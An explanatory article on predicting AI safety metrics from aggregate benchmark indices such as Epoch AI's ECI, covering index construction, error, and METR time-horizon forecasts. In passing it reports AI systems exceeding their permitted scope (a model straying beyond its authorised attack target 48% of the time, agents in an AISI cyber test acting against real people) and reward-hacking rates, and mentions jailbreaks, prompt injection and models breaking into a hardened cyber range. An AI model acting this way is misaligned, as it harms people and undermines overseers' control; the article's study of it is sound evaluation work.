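# Predicting safety metrics from aggregate AI benchmark trends across model releases

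## What is being predicted, and from what?

Predicting safety metrics from benchmark trends is a branch of AI forecasting. Its inputs are scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers publish results on many benchmarks with each new model. Safety metrics measure whether a model can do dangerous things, whether it tends to misbehave, and how well its safeguards work. They cost more to obtain than benchmark scores and exist for fewer models, so forecasters combine each model's benchmark scores into a single capability score, called an aggregate index, and try to infer the safety metrics from it.

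The release of GPT-6.2 Astra shows the order in which results tend to be published. OpenAI launched the model on 17 November 2026 and, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, reported that it scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on a benchmark of multi-step professional assignments. The same day, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed the model five points above GPT-6 Astra on the company's own aggregate index.

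Two weeks later the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a different kind of result from Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built with hardened defences and no planted way in. AISI asked models to gain administrative control of the network's research domain. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

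On launch day, a forecaster could reasonably have guessed that the new model would be a stronger attacker, because it scored above its predecessor on the index. The size of the change was much harder to guess. The five-point increase did not change the success rate, because GPT-6 Astra had already reached the ceiling, but the median run became almost two thirds shorter. An index score alone also doesn't show how capable a model must be to succeed on this network. The details of the test matter too, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended.

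Some safety results are published with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), also dated 17 November, has sections on biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities and on safeguards. Independent results tend to come later, partly because of the labour involved. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that one of its main evaluations usually takes one to two weeks or more. Security problems can also delay results. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after agents in one of them acted against real people, and announced on 1 October in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most evaluation could resume. Sometimes the tester has no access to the model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites an AISI letter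 saying that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

### Indices and release histories

A single benchmark gives a narrow picture of a model and soon saturates, meaning that the leading models all score near the maximum and it no longer separates them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by fitting one statistical model to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which puts the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark on a common scale. The research organisation Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on 41 benchmarks and gives higher scores to models that do better on harder ones. Artificial Analysis' index uses a different scale, so point gains on the two indices are not directly comparable.

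Any such index represents capability as a single number. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is not literally true but assume it for simplicity. Whether the simplification causes problems depends on what the forecaster wants to predict.

A release history is the sequence of models one developer has published, with their dates and scores. OpenAI's includes GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. These histories are short, and their safety scores have gaps because evaluators choose which models to test.

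### Time horizon

The safety-relevant measure that forecasters most often try to predict is METR's time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR first establishes how long each task takes a person. For most tasks it pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. In its usual form the curve is

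P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, since P is one half when t equals h. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which P reaches 0.8, which works out at h divided by 4^(1/β). It is always the shorter of the two.

The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work unattended. A model with a two-hour horizon can also have a success rate far from 50% on a particular two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

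Forecasters usually work with the logarithm of the horizon, so that each doubling counts as an equal step, but these steps may not be equal in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

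### Three kinds of safety metric

Dangerous capabilities are things a model can do on request that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into Zero Energy. AISI also tracks simpler cyber tasks. The success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from 9% in late 2023 to 50% two years later, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The time horizon also belongs here because it measures how much a model could do on its own.

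Propensities are a model's tendencies to misbehave when nobody has asked it to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

Safeguard strength is how hard it is to get a model to do what its developer has tried to prevent. AISI measures it by how much time experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that overrides the safeguards across a range of harmful requests. For biological misuse, jailbreaking the second of two models released six months apart took about 40 times as much effort as jailbreaking the first. A higher value is better on this measure but usually worse on the other two kinds.

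The three need not move together. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, success against Zero Energy rose from none of the runs to all of them, while the rate of straying out of scope fell from 48% to zero. The out-of-scope rates are the developer's own and cover one type of scenario. The two results are compatible because a developer can train a model to be better at attacking networks and also to stay within its instructions. AISI draws the same distinction for self-replication, saying that a perfect score on its benchmark of the necessary skills would not show that a model would try to copy itself unprompted.

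Comparisons across developers give similar results. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' scores for safe conduct with their ratings on LMArena, a widely used measure of general language ability, and found a correlation of only about 0.10.

Some safeguards are not part of the model, so they can be even further removed from what an index measures. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a benchmark of harmful requests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect safety scores because moderation software blocked every attack prompt before it reached the model. A developer could add or remove such a filter overnight without changing any capability score.

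The developer that does best on one safety measure may not do best on another, so a forecast has to name the specific metric it predicts. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* covers results from the security company Gray Swan. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. Its rate was 0.8%, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two other Google models did best on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

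### Notation, fits and residuals

The data for a forecast form a table with one row per model, listing the developer, the release date, the index value A and the safety metric Y. Y may be a success rate, a rate of misbehaviour, hours of expert effort or the logarithm of a time horizon. Many rows have a value for A but none for Y.

A regression line is the straight line that best summarises how Y varies with A:

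Y = a + bA + e

The residual, e, is the model's measured value of Y minus the value on the line. A positive residual means that the model has more of Y than predicted from its index score. The constants a and b are chosen to minimize the sum of the squared residuals, and b is the average difference in Y between models one index point apart.

Ho and colleagues regressed the natural logarithm of METR's time horizon, in minutes, on their capability score, with slope b = 3.69 and intercept a = −4.58. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scores 2.65, which gives a predicted horizon of about 181 minutes. METR's figure is 137 minutes (2 hours 17 minutes). If METR's setting for GPT-5 is comparable, the horizon is roughly a quarter shorter than predicted, a residual of about −0.28 on the logarithmic scale.

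R-squared describes how closely a set of models follows the line. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the sum of the squared residuals to the sum of the squared distances of the Y values from their average. A value of 1 means every model lies on the line, and 0 means the line does no better than guessing the average for every model. Ho and colleagues fitted their line on about 60% of the models, kept the rest for validation, and reported an R-squared of 0.85. R-squared can be negative on models left out of the fit, as it was when they used SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, as the only predictor.

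High R-squared values can be misleading. FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics, reached 0.97 on its own, but the comparison covered only around ten models, and Ho and colleagues suspect that the small sample explains the high value. For the same typical prediction error, R-squared is also higher when the models' horizons range from minutes to hours than when they are close together.

Rank correlation compares only the order of the models. It is +1 if Y and A put them in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed, and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated. It suits metrics whose units are arbitrary or whose values bunch at one end. It can also compare two safety metrics directly. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang and Han, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.72 across 19 models between a test of agents' compliance with harmful requests and a separate jailbreak test, after adjusting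 for general knowledge. Because both tests score harmful compliance, Wang and Han take the agreement as evidence that the tests measure that specific behavior rather than safety in general.

A level fit is a regression of Y on A across models, regardless of developer or date. A within-developer trend is the change in Y from one release to the next by the same developer.

### Three forecasting tasks

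The easiest task is to estimate Y for a released model whose Y nobody has measured. In mid-2026 METR's list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. The forecaster knows A and uses the level fit to estimate Y. Suppose the question is whether GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper model that OpenAI launched alongside GPT-6.2 Astra, could break into Zero Energy. Artificial Analysis scored it level with GPT-6 Astra, which did break in, so a forecaster using that index would lean towards yes.

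That inference holds only if the new model lies about as close to the line as earlier ones did, but deviations from the line differ systematically between developers. When Ho and colleagues used their capability scores to predict results on individual benchmarks, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A forecaster who knows a developer's past residuals can correct for them.

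Forecasting Y for a developer's next release is harder because A is also unknown. The forecaster can extend the developer's past trend in Y, or predict the next value of A and convert the gain into a change in Y. The second method requires that past gains in A at that developer have come with a regular change in Y, which a good fit between the levels of A and Y does not guarantee. This relationship is especially vulnerable to change for propensities and safeguards, since a developer can train against an unwanted behavior or add a new filter between releases.

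The remaining task is to forecast the best value of Y that any developer's model will have reached by a given date. This requires the frontier to keep advancing at the same pace, either in Y itself or in A. If the forecast uses A, the line from A to Y must also hold for A scores higher than any yet seen.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, made a forecast of this kind on 14 January 2026 by extending Y. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts that the longest measured 50% horizon was then about five hours, and that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the trend had sped up, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. By early March she thought the forecast was much too conservative, because METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours.

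The 95% interval around that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's suite had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. That interval is wider than the range between Cotra's 20th and 80th percentiles, so the measurement could hardly have settled whether she was right. In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. A forecaster who compares horizons from before and after the update has to check that Y still means the same thing.

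## How is an aggregate index built, and why does it move slowly?

An aggregate index has to compare models that were tested on different benchmarks, because evaluators rarely run old models on new benchmarks and they drop benchmarks that have saturated. Raw scores are a poor measure of capability across different benchmarks, since 40% on a hard one can require more capability than 90% on an easy one. Ho and colleagues built a common scale that avoids this problem.

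### The Rosetta Stone model

Their formula predicts a model's score on a benchmark from three numbers:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has a predicted score of 50%, and the slope sets how fast the score rises around that point. The slope is steep when the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard and shallow when they range from easy to hard.

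If a benchmark has a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 2.0, GPT-4o's estimated capability of 1.77 makes the number inside the sigmoid 2 × (1.77 − 2.0) = −0.46, so its predicted score is 39%. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has an estimated capability of 2.65, which gives 2 × (2.65 − 2.0) = 1.3 and a predicted score of 79%.

The same arithmetic can place a model on the scale even if it was never tested on this benchmark. Suppose another model scores 50% on it, which puts that model's capability at 2.0, and 88% on an easier benchmark with the same slope. The easier benchmark must then have a difficulty of about 1.0. If an older model was tested only on the easier benchmark and scored 27%, its estimated capability is about 0.5, so the formula predicts a score of about 5% on the harder one.

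Links like these connect the whole dataset. The 1,324 scores fill only about a fifth of the full table of models and benchmarks, or about seven per model. Some scores come from Epoch AI's own runs, which use a consistent setup. The rest come from outside sources, whose setups often differ from model to model. Ho and colleagues dropped any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks, since such a model would be only weakly connected to the others.

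The fit estimates 255 numbers: a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. Ho and colleagues use least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared residuals, and add a small penalty on large values to keep the estimates from becoming extreme. The fit does not use release dates or training compute, so any rise in capability over time comes from the scores alone.

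Two of the 255 numbers have to be fixed by convention because the scores cannot determine them. Only the difference C − D matters, so adding 1 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. So does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older benchmark of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A capability of 0 therefore means a predicted score of 50% on WinoGrande. Because this zero point is a convention, a model at 2 is not twice as capable as a model at 1. Differences are easier to interpret by comparison with familiar models. For example, o1-mini, at 2.16, is about halfway between GPT-4, at 1.60, and GPT-5, at 2.65.

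The exact shape of the curve matters little. A straight line that stops at 0% and 100% fits the data about as well as the sigmoid, with an R-squared of 0.87 compared with 0.86.

### From the model to the ECI

The public ECI uses the same formula on a more convenient scale, with Epoch AI setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Ho and colleagues estimate the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so one of their units equals about 24 ECI points. The conversion is approximate because their GPT-5 estimate is for the high reasoning setting, while Epoch AI's anchor is the medium setting, according to the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

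On the ECI scale, the slope of 2 in the example above becomes about 0.08 per point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the same slope for WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has the same difficulty as WeirdML (145.4) but a slope of 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model must gain about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI has also replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope instead of a single best one. The published ECI is the average of a model's range, with a 90% interval. Each benchmark has its own noise level in the fit, so erratic benchmarks influence the result less. A model qualifies for the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9.

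Many models have several scores on the same benchmark, from different prompts or reasoning settings. Ho and colleagues use the highest of these scores, and the public ECI also gives each model one value based on its best score on each benchmark. The index therefore describes a model under favourable conditions. The highest of several noisy scores also tends to be too high, especially for models that evaluators have tested many times. A forecaster who pairs the index with a safety metric should check which settings the safety evaluators used.

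ECI points, like the original units, are easiest to understand as gaps between known models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used the index to measure how outdated the models in academic papers are. The median paper tested models 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) and Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9).

Anthropic's version, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), uses the same method but adds the company's internal benchmarks. A model's position depends on the benchmarks in the fit, so its AECI and its public ECI can differ even when the two scales share an anchor. In April, Anthropic (2026) revised the naming in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview to distinguish its version from the public one.

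Outsiders cannot rebuild the AECI because they lack the internal scores. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reports that Anthropic published the values only as a plot, so the post uses numbers read off that plot. The first version of the plot also set the wrong model to 130. Anthropic had released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024, and it used the later one as the anchor, whereas Epoch AI uses the earlier. Ho and colleagues put the two models 0.16 units apart, about a fifth of the distance from the June model to GPT-5. Anthropic corrected the anchor in its next system card, but anyone comparing AECI values has to check which version they come from.

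### Averages, principal components and Elo ratings

The simplest index is an average of benchmark scores. It works well if every model takes the same tests, but otherwise a developer could raise its average by reporting only easy benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index is closer to this design than the ECI is. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes the Intelligence Index as combining a set of evaluation suites that all models take under consistent conditions. An average also has a maximum, so once its benchmarks saturate, the publisher has to replace them, and scores from before and after the change are no longer comparable. The ECI has no maximum, and harder benchmarks can join the same scale as long as some models have taken both the old and the new ones.

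A first principal component is a weighted sum of benchmark scores, with the weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. A benchmark whose scores correlate with those of most other benchmarks therefore gets a large weight. Unlike the ECI, this method doesn't estimate how difficult each benchmark is. It also needs a complete table of scores, so the analyst must first fill in missing scores with estimates.

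Elo ratings, which originated in chess, come from contests between pairs of models. On LMArena, people see two answers to the same request and vote for the better one. The gap between two models' ratings corresponds to the chance that one beats the other. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that this gives Elo a real unit, but one that means nothing outside the contest. The spacing of ECI values follows instead from modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the ECI scale, but that other quantities need not rise linearly with it.

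### Why the index moves slowly

A single benchmark score can change between releases for reasons that have little to do with general capability, such as a prompt format that suits one model, a lucky run, or training data that happens to resemble the test. Combining benchmarks reduces these errors if they are independent. If each benchmark's error has standard deviation s, the error of an average of n benchmarks has standard deviation s/√n, so averaging 25 benchmarks reduces it to a fifth. The ECI benefits in the same way, although it is not a plain average.

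Few models get the full benefit. With seven scores, about the average in Ho and colleagues' data, the error falls only to 38% of its original size. Shared errors are a bigger problem because more benchmarks cannot remove them. If the errors on any two benchmarks have a correlation of ρ, the error of the average is

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With ρ = 0.2 and 25 benchmarks, this is 48% of s, and no number of benchmarks could bring it below 45%.

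A developer that trains heavily on benchmark-style problems would cause a shared error, since many of its scores would rise at once. Ho and colleagues tested for this by estimating capabilities twice, once from benchmarks that leading developers report results on and once from benchmarks they don't. The estimates from the first group were 0.12 units higher, or about 3 ECI points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The test compares averages over many models, so it could miss a single developer that games benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than others.

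Averaging dilutes real changes along with errors. If a new release gains 25 percentage points on one of 25 benchmarks and nothing on the others, a simple average rises by one point. A model could therefore become much better at finding software vulnerabilities with little change in its index score.

The index's units also make progress look slower than it would on a single benchmark. An increase from 145 to 150 on the ECI looks small on a chart, but Epoch AI expects it to raise a model's ARC-AGI score from 48% to 72%.

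Trend charts often show only the models that set a record, so they never show a fall. Ho and colleagues estimate the rate of progress from models that were the most capable when they came out. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 (December 2024) is at 2.28, GPT-4.5 (February 2025), which is not a reasoning model, is at 2.09, and o3 (April 2025) is at 2.51. A chart of records leaves out GPT-4.5, so it shows a rise from 2.28 to 2.51 instead of a fall of 0.19 followed by a rise of 0.42. Selecting only record-setters also favours models whose capability the fit overestimates, because they are more likely to set a record.

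### Revisions and error bars

A model's index value can change even if nobody tests the model again. Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks jointly, so new results can change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, and that changes the estimated capability of every model tested on it. For example, the main analysis in Ho and colleagues' paper uses data from 2023 onwards. When they added about 100 older scores, GPT-5's value fell from 2.65 to 2.61 and GPT-4's rose from 1.60 to 1.62, so the gap between them shrank by about 6%.

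Epoch AI anchors the ECI by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150, so neither score has error bars. If new results suggested that GPT-5 was stronger than previously thought, its score would stay at 150 and other models' scores would change instead. To check an old forecast fairly, a forecaster therefore needs a copy of the index from the time of the forecast.

The index also depends on which benchmarks are included, and that choice is partly arbitrary. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any questions. Ho and colleagues tested the effect of benchmark choice by refitting the statistical model 100 times, each time leaving out a random selection of benchmarks. The estimated yearly gain at the frontier mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units, compared with 0.55 in the main analysis. The long-run trend is therefore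 fairly robust, but the gap between two particular models can still depend on a few benchmarks.

Error bars tend to widen at the frontier when hard benchmarks are scarce. A score measures capability most precisely when it is near 50%. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, a difference of one percentage point corresponds to 0.02 capability units at a score of 50%, but to 0.17 units at 97%. Scores are less noisy near the maximum, which partly offsets this, but under Epoch AI's assumptions about noise, a score of 97% still leaves about three times as much uncertainty about a model's capability as a score of 50%.

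A new frontier model scores near the maximum on most older benchmarks, so its estimate depends mainly on a few hard ones. The difficulty of these hard benchmarks is uncertain because few models have done well on them, which leaves most scores on the flat bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates how hard the newest benchmarks are, which would inflate the estimated capability of the first models to do well on them. This is another shared error, because it affects every frontier model whose estimate relies on the same benchmark. Once stronger models have been tested, a refit can lower both the benchmark's estimated difficulty and the earlier models' estimated capability.

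### How well does one number fit?

A single index makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI checked this on 15 benchmarks by computing the rank correlation between each pair. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch AI takes this as support for a single scale because the second figure is nearly as high as the first. The ECI's correlations with the 15 benchmarks had a median of 0.90 and a minimum of 0.46, but this is weaker evidence because all of them are inputs to the index.

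Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates inflates such correlations. Its example is METR's time horizon, for which the data run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any benchmark would put those two models in the same order. If two benchmarks both rank three models from 2025 above three models from 2023, but rank the models within each year in opposite orders, their rank correlation is −1 within each year and +0.54 across all six models. Small samples also make the correlations less reliable, since some pairs of benchmarks may share as few as five models. Two random orderings of five models have a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

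Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for further dimensions. The analysis covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and it fills in missing scores using those of the five most similar models. The first component accounts for about half of the variance. Its weights are all positive and fairly even, so it is close to a simple average and seems to reflect general capability.

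The second component is much weaker and only borderline significant when compared with random data of the same shape, but its meaning is surprisingly clear. It has positive weights on benchmarks that require using a computer or acting over many steps, and negative weights on video, visual physics and the hardest FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values are all Claude models, while the five with the lowest are all from OpenAI. The other components look like noise. Filling in missing scores from similar models makes models look more alike than they are, so it may have hidden some real differences.

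The pattern partly persists in newer models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares the general ECI with versions built only from software or mathematics benchmarks. Claude models from most generations score higher on the software version than on the general ECI. On the mathematics version, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 score within a point of their general ECI, while earlier models fell further below theirs.

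Kim and colleagues found a much weaker relationship between general and agentic ability. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents on web browsing, financial analysis, Minecraft planning, office work, software engineering and command-line tasks. The models' average scores on these benchmarks had a correlation of only 0.45 with their general capability, as measured by an extended version of Artificial Analysis' index. A forecaster who used the general index to predict which of these models were better agents would often have been wrong.

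Nine models are too few to measure a correlation precisely, which makes the finding less striking. A standard 95% interval around 0.45 runs from about −0.3 to 0.86, which includes Epoch AI's median values. Two of the six benchmarks used only 20 tasks each, which makes their scores noisy, and noise lowers a correlation. The models were also released closer together than those in the METR data, so general improvement over time raised the correlation less. Epoch AI's figures probably overstate how well an index separates models released around the same time, and 0.45 may understate it.

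### Deep and contingent explanations

Benchmark scores could rise together for two reasons, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". On the deep explanation, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. On the contingent explanation, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but they rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for all of the improvements at the same time.

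Both explanations predict that a first component will dominate the benchmark data, so its dominance doesn't show which is correct. AI history has examples of each. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early language models, trained only to predict text, beat specialised systems on a wide range of language tasks. Epoch AI treats the second component as weak evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Developers' heavy spending on training material for particular industries may be stronger evidence, but they might spend this money even if the training also improved other skills.

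A better test would be to build a benchmark of some unusual skill that models have not trained on, and see whether the scores follow general capability. This is hard because outsiders don't know what the training data contain. Well-known benchmarks may also make abilities look more separate than they are, because the benchmarks that attract the most attention are those on which the best models do badly.

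The difference matters most for a metric that has no counterpart in the index. Suppose a forecaster wants to predict how well models can troubleshoot laboratory experiments, a skill no developer is working on. If the deep explanation is right, the skill should rise with the index anyway, and a relationship estimated on past models should hold for the next ones. If the contingent explanation is right, the past relationship exists only because developers improved this skill, or one close to it, alongside the others. A change in one developer's priorities could then end that relationship. The skill might stall while the index keeps rising, or jump when a developer starts training for it while the index hardly changes.

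Some safety metrics would probably track the index in either case. For example, the ability to attack a computer network depends heavily on coding skill, which every leading developer is trying to improve. We can't infer much about propensities from either explanation, because both concern capabilities.

The index could also keep rising for years under either explanation. Epoch AI expects that developers can raise scores on every benchmark if they have suitable training data and enough computing power. If abilities are separate, developers have to train for each one, and a skill they neglect would fall behind, but the index would not show it.

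## How closely does an index track the length of tasks models can complete?

METR's time horizon is the best-documented case of predicting a safety metric from an index. Several analysts have fitted lines that predict the horizon from an index, and some have used them to forecast specific models' horizons before METR published its results. The fits look very close, but most of the forecasts missed by a factor of 1.3 to 1.9.

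### Fits across released models

Ho and colleagues fitted the line horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58), which had an R-squared of 0.85 on the 40% of models they kept for validation. Its errors can still be fairly large. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) lists METR's horizons for 19 models, which range from 4 minutes to 12 hours. The natural logarithms of these horizons have a standard deviation of about 1.67. With that much spread, an R-squared of 0.85 implies a typical error of √0.15 × 1.67 = 0.65 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 1.9. If the line predicts two hours, the measured horizon could easily be one hour or nearly four.

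Single benchmarks usually do worse than the index. Of the 38 benchmarks in Ho and colleagues' data, 20 shared fewer than five models with METR's data, too few for a comparison. The other 18 had a median R-squared of 0.62. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, reached 0.75. Six benchmarks did better than the index, but each shared at most 13 models with METR's data, about half as many as the index did.

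FrontierMath is one of those six, with an R-squared of 0.97 on about ten models. If Ho and colleagues split these models the same way, only about four remained for validation. A squared correlation of 0.97 across four models has a standard 95% interval from about 0.2 to almost 1. FrontierMath's result is also among the best of 18, and picking the best of many noisy results favours lucky ones.

These figures are unstable. For SWE-bench Verified, R-squared was negative in Ho and colleagues' validation but 0.86 in Donahue's newer data on 14 models. Donahue's figure was calculated on the same models used to fit the line, which makes a high value easier to achieve. A stricter check leaves out one model at a time, refits the line and predicts the omitted model's horizon. On this check, single benchmarks had median errors of 28% to 73%. Donahue's own index, which applies Ho and colleagues' method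 to developer-reported scores, had a median error of 22% across all 19 models and 9% across the 14 models of the reasoning era.

The close fit is less surprising once the two formulas are side by side. METR's success curve can be written as

P = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

which has the same form as Ho and colleagues' σ(α(C − D)). The logarithm of the horizon takes the place of capability, and the logarithm of the human time takes the place of difficulty. The log horizon is therefore a capability score too, estimated from a single suite of tasks. If that suite draws on the same general ability as other benchmarks, the two scores should lie close to a straight line.

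*How to game the METR plot* makes the related criticism that the horizon may add little information beyond a model's average accuracy. Its author assumed the same slope for every model, estimated horizons from average accuracy alone, and recovered METR's exponential trend. A METR employee replied that the trend doesn't depend on the choice of curve. The horizon grows exponentially because task lengths in the suite are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores have improved at a roughly steady rate.

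When all models share a common slope, the fitted horizon depends only on a model's weighted average success rate. METR (2026) found that a common slope predicted results on unseen task families better than a separate slope for each model. A good fit between an index and the horizon therefore mainly shows that the index can predict average accuracy on another set of software tasks. It is weaker evidence of how well a model would handle long projects outside the suite.

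### From index points to doubling times

A line from the index to the horizon also converts the index's growth rate into the horizon's. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability rises by 0.55 units a year. Multiplying by the slope of 3.69 gives a yearly rise of 2.03 in the natural log of the horizon, so the horizon should grow by a factor of e^2.03, or about 7.6, each year. The doubling time is 12 × ln 2 / 2.03, or about four months.

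The main text of their paper gives a doubling time of about five months, but the footnote with this calculation gives four. A five-month doubling time would require a gain of 0.45 units a year, which is the bottom of their 95% interval. The horizon would double in 3.4 months at the top of the interval, 0.67 units a year.

The slope also implies that the horizon doubles with every increase of about 0.19 units, or 4.5 points on the public ECI. Epoch AI reported a similar figure, about five points per doubling, when it launched the index. Each additional ECI point therefore corresponds to a roughly 15% longer horizon, so small disagreements about a model's index value change the forecast.

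For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, *How good is Mythos?* estimated a public ECI of 160.35 from the benchmarks that Epoch AI uses and for which Anthropic had reported scores. Replacing SWE-bench Verified with a newer coding benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and adding a few others raised the estimate to 161.5. If the predicted horizon doubles with every five ECI points, this change of benchmarks alone lengthens it by about 17%.

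### Is the horizon an input to the index?

Ho and colleagues' list of 38 benchmarks includes neither METR's horizon nor the three task sets behind it (HCAST, RE-Bench and SWAA). Including the horizon would have made part of its correlation with the index automatic. The public ECI accepts only benchmarks scored between 0 and 1, which excludes a horizon in minutes. Epoch AI publishes the horizons separately and, according to its *METR Time Horizons*, takes them directly from METR's analysis.

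The index and the horizon cover some of the same skills. Ho and colleagues' benchmarks include SWE-bench Verified, Terminal Bench (work in a computer's command line) and Cybench (security challenges), while METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An index should predict a metric more easily when its benchmarks test some of the same skills than when none of them do.

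Outsiders cannot fully check the AECI, whose inputs Anthropic describes as "hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal" (quoted by Donahue). Anthropic also runs AI research tasks, such as speeding up low-level code, with pass marks expressed in hours of human work. If the AECI includes tasks like these, it may overlap with METR's suite more than the public index does.

### Forecasts for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex

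In December 2025, Epoch AI used the ECI to predict the horizons of three recent models. Aigazine reports an R-squared of 0.92 for the fit. METR published its result for Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December and its results for the other two in early February.

Another forecast, which Donahue cites as prior work, followed in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. The forecaster extended the ECI with newer benchmarks and fitted a line to the horizons of eight models released since o3, giving more weight to the most capable ones.

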